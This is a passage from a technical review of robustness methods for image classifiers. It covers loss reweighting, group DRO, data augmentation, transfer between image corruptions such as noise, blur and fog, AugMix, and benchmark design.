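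The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so under any weights, the parameters can differ from their starting values only by a linear combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one setting of the parameters within this limit fits every label. Changing the weights affects how training gets there but not the solution itself. Adding a new input usually changes the solution because it adds a direction in which the parameters can move and a label they must fit.

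Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, even with a small L2 penalty. A penalty 100 times larger produced three different models, but their training loss no longer reached zero.

They also proved a version for very wide neural networks with squared loss. As the width grows, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted and ordinary models shrinks to zero. With an L2 penalty, if the training error is below ε, the outputs differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε. So the penalty changes the model little unless it noticeably affects the fit to the training data.

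These proofs assume fully connected networks so wide that training hardly changes their internal features, but in practice, networks learn new features as they train. For classification without a penalty, the proof covers only linear models. The theory also assumes long training, so it doesn't apply to a brief fine-tuning run on a large language model.

The fading also depends on the loss function. Zhai and colleagues point to losses that shrink more slowly than the logistic loss as an example gets further from the boundary. If the loss in the boundary example were 1 divided by the size of the correct score, the best boundary would be about 1.73 with a minority weight of 1 and 0.97 with a weight of 100, at any slope.

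### Group DRO and regularisation

Group DRO has the same problem in a more obvious form. If a network has almost no loss on any training example, its training loss on the worst group is also almost zero, so training can barely reduce it further. The network may still do badly on new examples from that group.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed this on three datasets. Waterbirds has the misleading backgrounds described earlier. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The researchers trained networks with standard settings, with a much stronger L2 penalty, or for only a few passes through the data.

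| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard settings | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard settings | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

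With standard settings, every network fitted at least 99% of its worst group's training examples, and group DRO helped by 17 points on Waterbirds but made no real difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The strong penalties, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size, stopped the networks from fitting every example, so the training method affected which groups were fitted well. On Waterbirds, ordinary training fitted only 35.7% of the small group's training examples, while group DRO fitted 97.5% and still classified 99.1% of all the training pictures correctly. On MultiNLI, strong penalties did not help, and only early stopping did.

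Some rows of the table overstate group DRO's advantage because regularisation made ordinary training much worse. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for simple reweighting by group size and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Simple reweighting gave most of the gain on images, provided training stopped at the right time. On MultiNLI, simple reweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

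Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned, so that training gave small groups more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

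Their proof that group DRO converges holds only for convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global one, and neural networks do not have convex losses. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, proved a guarantee for a non-convex case, but only for a single neuron. The evidence that group DRO works in large networks still comes from experiments. The method also needs group labels for the training data.

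### Why weights help early

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the period before the weights lose their effect. They trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Under ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40 and common from rare digits by step 150. It began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With reweighting, it learned all of these distinctions by about step 70.

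Their explanation uses a simplified model in which the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the table of training labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the distinctions between common classes are about √R times as strong. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes the strengths equal, so the model learns all the distinctions at the same speed. Training with or without these weights still reaches the same solution.

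This model replaces every image with a freely adjustable list of numbers, so it can explain how fast a network fits rare training examples, but not how well the network will do on new ones.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses two-layer networks that can use either a simple spurious feature or a more complex reliable one. The easier the spurious feature is to learn, the more slowly the network learns the reliable one. Discarding majority examples should make the network learn the spurious feature more slowly. The theory also gives a minimum training time for the first model in Just Train Twice. If training stops too soon, that model's mistakes may not match the minority group.

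### When the model cannot fit everything

Developers often freeze a large network and retrain only its last layer. That layer is small enough that it may be unable to fit all of the retraining data, so the weights can have a lasting effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large they should be. They assumed two bell-shaped classes and squared loss, and let δ be the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. If the rare class makes up a share π of the data, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

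ρ = (1−π)/π + [(1−π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight, which is 4 if the rare class is 20% of the data. With one feature for every five examples (δ = 0.2), the formula gives a weight of 7. As δ approaches 0.4, the required weight goes to infinity, and beyond that no weight can equalise the errors.

The formulas also let us compare weighting with discarding majority examples until the classes are equal. In the same case, with each class centred two standard deviations from the midpoint, weighting gives an error of about 5.5% on both classes and discarding gives about 9.1%. Byrd and Lipton found discarding more effective, but their networks could fit every training example. The better method depends on whether the model must still fit some examples less well in order to fit others.

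Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs of hair and of trucks and aeroplanes. To apply it, they had to estimate how many features the network actually used, which came to only two or three. With only 20 retraining images, the larger weights improved the result for the worse class compared with the usual weights. With 1,000 images of hair, neither theory predicted the best weight well.

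Even where reweighting works, it may do little more than move a threshold. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) finds that in logistic regression, reweighting mostly shifts the intercept and leaves the direction of the boundary almost unchanged. The model then predicts the rare class more readily for every input, which catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. In simulations for *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting sometimes shifted errors onto smaller groups in which the condition being predicted was more common. The paper notes that reweighting may instead correct a harm if the labels undercount a group's true cases.

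### How many copies it takes

On a line, one corrupted copy was enough to move the boundary. Images have thousands of dimensions, and Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) showed in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* that data with many dimensions can require far more copies. In d dimensions, developers must add at least d + 1 examples to guarantee that every linear boundary that fits the data stays some distance from the original points. If the added examples are slightly altered copies, some datasets need a copy of every original example.

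For random noise of size r, they proved that the guaranteed distance is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

r · √[2 ln(N/p) / d]

where N is the number of noisy copies. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. With a million copies, the guarantee is at most 11% of the noise size (taking p = 0.01). Raising it to half the noise size would take more than 10^160 copies. Most random noise points in directions that hardly approach the boundary, so each copy constrains the model very little.

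Stronger noise requires far fewer copies, but it can mix the classes. In the same 3,072 dimensions, a million copies would very probably remain separable with noise about twelve times the original margin. Once the noise reaches about 15√d times the margin, or roughly 830 times here, even the simplest dataset, with only two points, almost certainly stops being separable.

These results describe the worst of all the decision boundaries that fit the training data, but gradient descent tends to find a good one. They also concern random directions. Fog changes images more consistently, so fewer foggy copies may be enough to cover it. Those copies may be more likely to help with another corruption if it disturbs the same spatial frequencies as fog.

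### When correct examples raise ordinary error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labelled examples can do harm even if the model is large enough to fit them all. In their example, the right answer for an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, and training chooses the smallest parameters that fit the data.

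Suppose the true parameters are (1, 0, 1) and the only ordinary training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. The model learns the third parameter and leaves the others at zero, giving (0, 0, 1). A second example, (1, 1, 0), is then added, and its correct answer is also 1. The smallest parameters that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first parameter has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the second parameter, which was correct before, is now wrong by 0.5.

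The effect on test error depends on how much the test inputs vary in each direction. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and their average squares are λ₁ and λ₂, the expected squared error changes from λ₁ to 0.25λ₁ + 0.25λ₂, which is an increase whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though both training labels are correct and the model fits them perfectly.

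The new example fixed only the sum of two parameters, and the preference for small parameters split that sum incorrectly. A further example such as (1, 0, 0) would determine both. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the harm cannot occur if the combined data covers every direction, or if the test inputs vary equally in all directions. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training also shrank as the training set grew.

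They tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary model labels extra unlabelled images, and the robust model trains on those as well, which keeps it close to the ordinary model on natural pictures. In linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that this never raises ordinary error. The results on CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, were less complete:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
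|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training with robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Ordinary self-training on the same extra images | 96.4 | 0.3 |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the lost accuracy but not all of it, so the guarantee for linear regression did not hold here. The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of change made to the images. Training on rotated and shifted pictures instead raised accuracy on ordinary images slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

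*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) gives a general upper limit on the gap between training and test performance. One term in that limit grows as the augmented data becomes less like the original data. This supports keeping added examples realistic, but a higher upper limit does not prove that actual error will be higher.

### Randomising only what misleads

Developers can also add examples that break a misleading pattern. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied how to do this when a model has to work in new places, such as at wildlife cameras that supplied no training pictures. They divided the contents of a picture into four kinds:

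| | Similar at every camera | Different between cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Helps identify the species | The animal | The habitat |
| Does not help | Which way the animal faces | Whether there are two trees or three |

With few cameras, the number of trees in the background can correlate with the species by coincidence. Adding more cameras will remove the coincidence, but adding more photographs from the same cameras won't. Gao and colleagues proposed randomising such misleading background details while keeping the habitat. They call this targeted augmentation, although they chose what to change from knowledge of the task rather than by finding a failure slice.

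They analysed it in linear regression with unlimited data from each of D cameras. Let p be the number of camera-dependent features, counting both useful and misleading ones. The excess error is the error on new cameras beyond that of the best possible linear model. The constant K grows with the importance of the useful camera-dependent features.

- With no augmentation, the expected excess error is at least K(1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p.
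- Generic changes, such as flipping the picture, leave this result the same.
- Randomising everything that differs between cameras gives exactly K, however many cameras there are, because it also destroys the habitat information.
- Randomising only the misleading features gives an excess error that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

Their simulations use 5 useful and 500 misleading features. With those numbers and 200 cameras, the excess error is at least 0.60K without augmentation and, by their bound, at most about 0.06K with selective randomisation.

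They then tested networks on three real tasks. For wildlife, they pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species. For tumour detection, they varied the tissue stain's colour, which differs between hospitals. For birdsong, they pasted calls into other recordings from the same region and varied the sound levels. The table shows scores on new cameras, hospitals and microphones. Macro F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and counts every species equally.

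| Method | Wildlife (macro F1, %) | Tumours (accuracy, %) | Birdsong (macro F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | – | 27.8 |
| Best competing method | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| Pasting onto any background or region | 34.7 | – | 33.7 |
| Selective randomisation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Accuracy on familiar cameras and microphones rose as well, so there was no sign of the cost that Raghunathan and colleagues describe.

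Pasting onto any background is much like a matched random control, because it makes the same kind of change without regard to habitat. It accounted for 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on wildlife and 5.9 of the 10.0 gained on birdsong, and preserving the habitat added the rest. In the linear theory with unlimited data, randomising everything should have been the worst choice. But in simulations with only 5,000 examples, it beat no augmentation when there were few cameras, and the real datasets may be closer to that case.

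The gains were smaller with a stronger starting model. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, accuracy on tumours from a new hospital was 96.0% without augmentation and 97.1% when they varied the stain colour. On wildlife, augmentation raised the score from 43.5% to 45.5%. CLIP's earlier training may have made it less dependent on details such as stain colour.

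## Experiments that train on some corruptions and test on others

A network trained on foggy pictures might learn to handle only fog, or it might get better at degraded pictures in general. Researchers test this by training on some corruptions and measuring accuracy on others. Some experiments found almost no transfer to the held-out corruptions, while others found a good deal. Much of the difference depends on how closely the held-out corruption resembles something in the training data. The severity of the training corruptions probably matters too.

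### Specialists that failed on unfamiliar noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks on degraded photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second. The researchers also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on a single corruption such as blur, low contrast or rotation. Each network consistently beat people by a large margin on the corruption it was trained on.

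On other corruptions, the specialists did sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse than a network trained on ordinary colour photographs. The clearest failure was between uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

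Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight kinds of image, leaving out only one of the two types of noise. These networks did well on all eight kinds, including the other noise, but got only 11 to 14% right on the missing one. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise scored over 70%.

Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other corruption did better than the specialists on a few corruptions that were not in their training data. But they trained for 200 passes through the data rather than the specialists' 100, and the uniform-noise specialist also improved when it trained for 200. Most of the apparent benefit of a second corruption may therefore have come from longer training.

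The noise in these experiments was severe. Salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels. The researchers cut each picture's contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which made the noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture.

### Milder noise transfers better

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training on noise could transfer to other corruptions. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. In each batch, they added Gaussian noise to half of the images and left the rest clean. This noise shifts every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. They then tested the network on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of 15 corruptions.

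| Accuracy (%) | Clean pictures | All 15 corruptions | 3 noise types | Other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 39.2 | 27 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, best single strength | 75.9 | 49.4 | 59 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, the benchmark's five strengths | 76.1 | 49.2 | 65 | 45.2 |

(The noise column follows from the two averages beside it.)

Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions, so the last column is the best measure of transfer. Accuracy in that column rose by 4.8 points, compared with about 32 points on noise. Training on the exact strengths in the benchmark helped more with noise and less with everything else.

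Rusak and colleagues also trained on speckle noise, one of the benchmark's extra corruption types for tuning. This raised overall accuracy to 46.4%. Speckle noise resembles the three noise types in the test, so some of that gain probably comes from those three.

Rusak and colleagues chose the best noise strength by its score on ImageNet-C, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on a fresh set of corruptions. The result still contradicts the view that training on noise helps only with the same noise. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far more severe noise. But their own experiment also differed in starting from a trained network and keeping half of each batch clean, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to severity.

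### Why noise training can hurt on fog

Average performance over 12 corruptions can improve even when performance on some of them gets worse. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by training networks with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise-trained |
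|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

On ImageNet, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and average accuracy across the nine non-noise corruptions tested rose only from 53.5% to 53.7%. Rusak and colleagues got a larger gain from a different training procedure.

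Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as from sky to ground, and high frequencies are fine detail. Most of the energy in natural photographs is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so relative to what the photograph contains, it disturbs fine detail much more. A network trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast mainly alter.

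To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of a corruption's energy is at high frequencies:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

Here x is the original picture, C(x) is the corrupted version, and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Training on noise tended to help more when high frequencies made up a larger share of the difference between x and C(x).

A second experiment supports the explanation. The researchers placed a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies from every picture, then trained the network without adding noise. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and from 73.2% to 91.6% on pixelation, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog.

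But training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption isn't enough to make a network robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same average frequency profile as fog, and accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much accuracy, but can't ignore low frequencies because they contain so much of the information in photographs. The frequency account is therefore more useful for predicting the effects of noise training than for designing training data against fog.

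They also repeated the test of leaving out one corruption on CIFAR-10's version of the benchmark. For each corruption and severity, they trained on the other corruptions at that severity. Accuracy on the omitted corruption was higher than with ordinary training in 12 of 13 cases. On impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, it rose from 54.3% to 90.2%. On fog it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

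This is very different from the 11 to 14% that Geirhos and colleagues found. In both experiments, the training data included another type of noise, so training on a similar corruption doesn't explain the difference. The severity of the noise may explain it, but the experiments also used different images and different sets of corruptions.

### AugMix and the problem of near-duplicates

Developers can also avoid the benchmark's corruptions entirely and train on a wide mixture of other changes. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a well-known example. It uses simple operations such as rotating a picture, shifting it sideways, or reducing its number of colour levels. For each training picture, it builds several random chains of these operations, applies each chain to a separate copy, and blends the copies with the original:

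x_aug = m · x + (1 − m) · Σₖ wₖ · chainₖ(x)

The blending weights m and wₖ are random, and the wₖ add up to 1. The full method also adds a term to the loss that penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and blended versions. This term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

To keep the test fair, the designers left out operations that ImageNet-C includes, such as changes to contrast and brightness. But the remaining operations can still resemble the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks much like JPEG compression.

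Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained each network with a single AugMix operation, overlaying several altered copies of each picture. None of the operations was motion blur, but the geometric ones greatly improved accuracy on motion blur, while the colour ones did not. Overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph makes it look blurred, so the networks trained with geometric operations had in effect trained on something close to the test corruption.

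### Measuring how similar two changes are

To study this systematically, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure the distance between a training augmentation and a test corruption. They took a network with only standard training and used the activations of its last hidden layer, as GEORGE does for clustering. They represented an image change t by how much it moves those numbers on average:

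f(t) = average over pictures x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Here f̂(x) is the list of numbers for picture x. Two changes are close if they move these numbers in a similar direction by a similar amount, even if they affect individual pixels very differently.

An augmentation scheme such as AugMix produces many different changes, so the researchers sampled a set A of them and took the distance from the closest one to the average version of the corruption. They call this the minimal sample distance:

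MSD = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average over c of f(c)‖

Here c ranges over random versions of one corruption. Suppose 99 of 100 sampled augmentations are 10 units from impulse noise and one is 1 unit away. The average distance is 9.91, but the minimal sample distance is 1.

Mintun and colleagues showed why the minimum is more useful by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and testing them on impulse noise. Error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. A few relevant examples were enough, so a measure based on the average would have made most of these mixtures look much worse than they were.

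They then formed augmentation schemes from every combination of AugMix's nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, which gave 2⁹ = 512 schemes. For each scheme, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured its error on each of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. They computed the minimal sample distances from 100,000 sampled augmentations per scheme, averaging over 100 pictures and 100 versions of each corruption.

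Schemes closer to a corruption generally had lower error on it. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the schemes by distance gives the same order as ranking them by error. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions:

| Corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 |
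| Elastic stretching | 0.77 |
| Fog | 0.68 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 |
| Brightness | 0.27 |

The measure therefore works well for noise and blur but poorly for three of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is difficult because it is a single property that already varies a lot between photographs.

The correlation does not prove that similarity causes the improvement, because schemes with more operations are more likely to produce something close to any given corruption, and their variety might also help for other reasons. But the effect of each operation depended on the corruption. Solarising, which inverts the brighter parts of a picture, brought schemes closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, while sideways shifts brought them closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise.

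A further experiment used only one type of augmentation, AugMix. The researchers sampled 100,000 AugMix augmentations, sorted them by closeness to the test corruptions, and trained networks on subsets. About 1,000 randomly chosen augmentations worked as well as the usual AugMix training, which draws about five million. Training on only the closest ones improved accuracy by around one point, and about 100 of them were enough. Training on only the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points.

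The random subsets serve as a matched control. Compared with them, targeting adds little when a broad mixture already contains something similar to the test corruption, but excluding everything similar clearly hurts performance. This exact selection method requires knowing the test corruptions in advance, so developers couldn't use it against unknown ones.

### New corruptions chosen to be different

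If augmentation helps mainly with corruptions similar to the augmentations themselves, a method that does well on ImageNet-C may do worse on a benchmark with different corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built such a benchmark, called ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar").

Researchers wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the picture, and assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten. To avoid favouring the most severe corruptions, they kept only sets on which an ordinary network had about the same average error as on ImageNet-C. They measured how far each new corruption was from the closest corruption in ImageNet-C, and chose the set with the largest total distance. The chosen corruptions include checkerboards, sparkles, plasma-like noise and the rippling light seen through water. The researchers fixed the selection method before looking at how any robustness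 method performed.

They then tested ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of the image. AutoAugment uses a mixture of image operations that an algorithm chose to improve ordinary accuracy. Stylised training repaints photographs in the style of other images, and DeepAugment distorts them by passing them through an image-reproducing network that has been altered internally. For learned noise, Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate noise that confuses the classifier.

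| Training method | Error on the old 15 (%) | Error on the new 10 (%) | Improvement, old | Improvement, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
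| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian scored equally well on the old corruptions. On the new ones, AugMix kept about 60% of its improvement, while Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth. Every method still beat the baseline on average. The broader mixtures generally kept more of their gains, perhaps because they are more likely to include something similar to an unfamiliar corruption.

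The new set might be harder for any robust network, so the researchers also tested five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation. Two had slightly higher error on the new corruptions and three had lower error, including a vision transformer whose error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. General difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the results in the table.

Average scores on the new corruptions also depend heavily on which ones the benchmark includes. AugMix reduced error on one type of noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but made almost no difference to the two sparkle corruptions. The noise it helped with is conceptually similar to impulse noise, so the distance measure may have wrongly counted it as dissimilar. Without that noise and the checkerboards, average error on the remaining eight corruptions would be 57.4% for the baseline, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3%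 for AugMix.

Augmentation can also increase error on an individual corruption. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised error on colour fringing, the kind of coloured edges a poor lens produces, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruption types like examples in a dataset, with some for training, others for tuning and others for the final test. Fifteen corruption types are a very small dataset, even if each one is applied to thousands of pictures. The four extra corruptions that ImageNet-C supplies for tuning are too similar to the original 15 to be a good substitute for a separate set.

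### Do networks overfit to AugMix?

The smaller gains on new corruptions suggest that networks partly learn the particular changes in AugMix. *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation* (Piratla and Shankar, 2020) looked for signs of this by training a linear classifier to tell, from the activations of a network trained with AugMix, whether a picture was clean or augmented. If the network processed both in the same way, the classifier should have been unable to tell them apart.

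In the last layer before the output, the linear classifier did little better than guessing, with 50% to 55% accuracy. One layer earlier, it was right 77% of the time on ImageNet and 85% to 100% on the smaller datasets. The networks therefore kept information about whether a picture was augmented until quite late layers.

This is only weak evidence of overfitting, because a network may detect that a picture is distorted and correct for it, which could be a good way to become robust. Piratla and Shankar also split the final classifier's weights into a part shared between clean and augmented pictures and a part that differed between them. When they kept only the shared part, error on corrupted pictures went up. If the other part had been merely overfitted, removing it should have reduced the error.

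They then tested the networks on slightly changed versions of the training operations. In some tests, they did not blend the distorted picture with the original. In others, they raised the severity from 3, the training level, to 5 on AugMix's ten-point scale.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 92.6 | 71.2 |
| Severity 3, blended | 91.8 | 69.9 |
| Severity 3, not blended | 88.9 | 65.4 |
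| Severity 5, blended | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| Severity 5, not blended | 87.0 | 61.4 |

Accuracy fell by up to ten points on unblended pictures, although the networks had trained on all of these operations, so their robustness has limits even close to the training data. The drop may partly reflect difficulty rather than overfitting, because unblended pictures are more distorted than blended ones and any network would probably find them harder. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by comparing these networks with others trained on unblended pictures. The comparison between old and new corruptions is stronger evidence, because Mintun and colleagues matched the two sets for difficulty.

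### Should training always use the worst case?

Developers must also choose how severe the training corruptions should be. *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does the opposite of what may seem obvious, which is to pick the severities on which the model does worst. The paper studies segmentation, where a model labels every pixel in a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian.

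Their method, adaptive sensitivity analysis, uses 24 basic changes, such as making the picture bluer, darker, blurrier or tilted. Four times during training, it measures how accuracy falls as each change gets stronger. It also measures how far the altered pictures are from the originals in the features of a separate network, a distance called KID. It combines these into a curve:

g(α) = [A(0) − A(α)] / [A(0) − A(α_max)] − KID(α) / KID(α_max) + 2α / α_max

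Here α is the strength of the change and A(α) is the model's accuracy at that strength. The curve runs from 0 to 2 and is steepest where accuracy drops quickly while the pictures change little. The method chooses strengths at equal steps in the curve's height, so more of them fall in these sensitive ranges.

During training, it picks each type of change equally often. Within a type, it picks strength i with probability

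pᵢ = Aᵢ² / Σⱼ Aⱼ²

If a model's accuracy at four strengths is 70%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the method chooses them about 47%, 34%, 15% and 4% of the time. It favours the easier strengths but still includes some hard ones. (A caption in the paper describes the reverse, but the formula and the text's explanation both favour easier examples.) Zheng and colleagues justify favouring easier examples by citing earlier findings that segmentation models with higher accuracy on clean pictures also tend to be more robust.

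One experiment compared the full method with a version that sampled augmentations uniformly. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

| Overlap score (%) | Uniform sampling | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 69.7 | 71.8 |
| The basic changes used in training | 52.9 | 58.4 |
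| ImageNet-C corruptions | 31.4 | 32.6 |

The method improved accuracy most on the changes used in training. It gained only 1.2 points on the ImageNet-C corruptions, most of which were not in training. On real driving scenes in bad weather, one of three accuracy measures rose and the other two fell slightly. At night, the method labelled 32% of pixels correctly, compared with 55% for AutoAugment. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their method used darkening too rarely because it gives every type of change the same share of training.

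These results don't show that easier examples are better than the hardest ones. The uniform version dropped the whole sensitivity analysis, so we can't isolate the effect of the squared accuracies, and no version always trained on the worst case.

In a more direct comparison, *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise traffic signs, using a generator that had learned to add realistic snow or rain. They chose the weather for each picture in one of three ways: picking it at random, trying ten random versions and keeping the one with the highest loss, or adjusting the generator's settings step by step to increase the loss. They also varied how severe the training weather could be, and tested on the most severe level.

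| Accuracy (%) on the most severe weather | Snow, severe training | Rain, severe training | Rain, mild training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.1 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Worst of ten | 76.2 | 59.5 | – |
| Step-by-step search | 75.8 | 62.8 | 70.2 |

Searching for harder examples helped by about four points for rain but made no real difference for snow. Allowing only mild rain in training helped more, by about seven points, even though the test used the heaviest rain. The best result came from finding the hardest examples within a mild range. Severe rain may make some of these small pictures unreadable, so that the network learns little from them. For snow, however, some methods did two or three points better on the heaviest snow when training included severe snow.

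The researchers used four statistical tests to compare random choice with step-by-step search on accuracy and confidence for snow and rain. Only accuracy on rain differed significantly, and the search required ten extra steps per batch. Random choice is therefore a reasonable starting point for developers with limited computing power.

This experiment tests training for a known corruption, because the generator had learned snow and rain. Rusak and colleagues' results with learned noise are better evidence about unknown corruptions. On the 12 corruptions that are not noise, an ordinary network scored 42.3%. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy to 47.1%, and training against the learned noise raised it to 47.7%. A network trained on adversarial changes computed separately for each picture scored only 32.0%. Searching for the worst case can therefore improve slightly on Gaussian noise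 or make a network much less accurate than an ordinary one, depending on which changes the search allows.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

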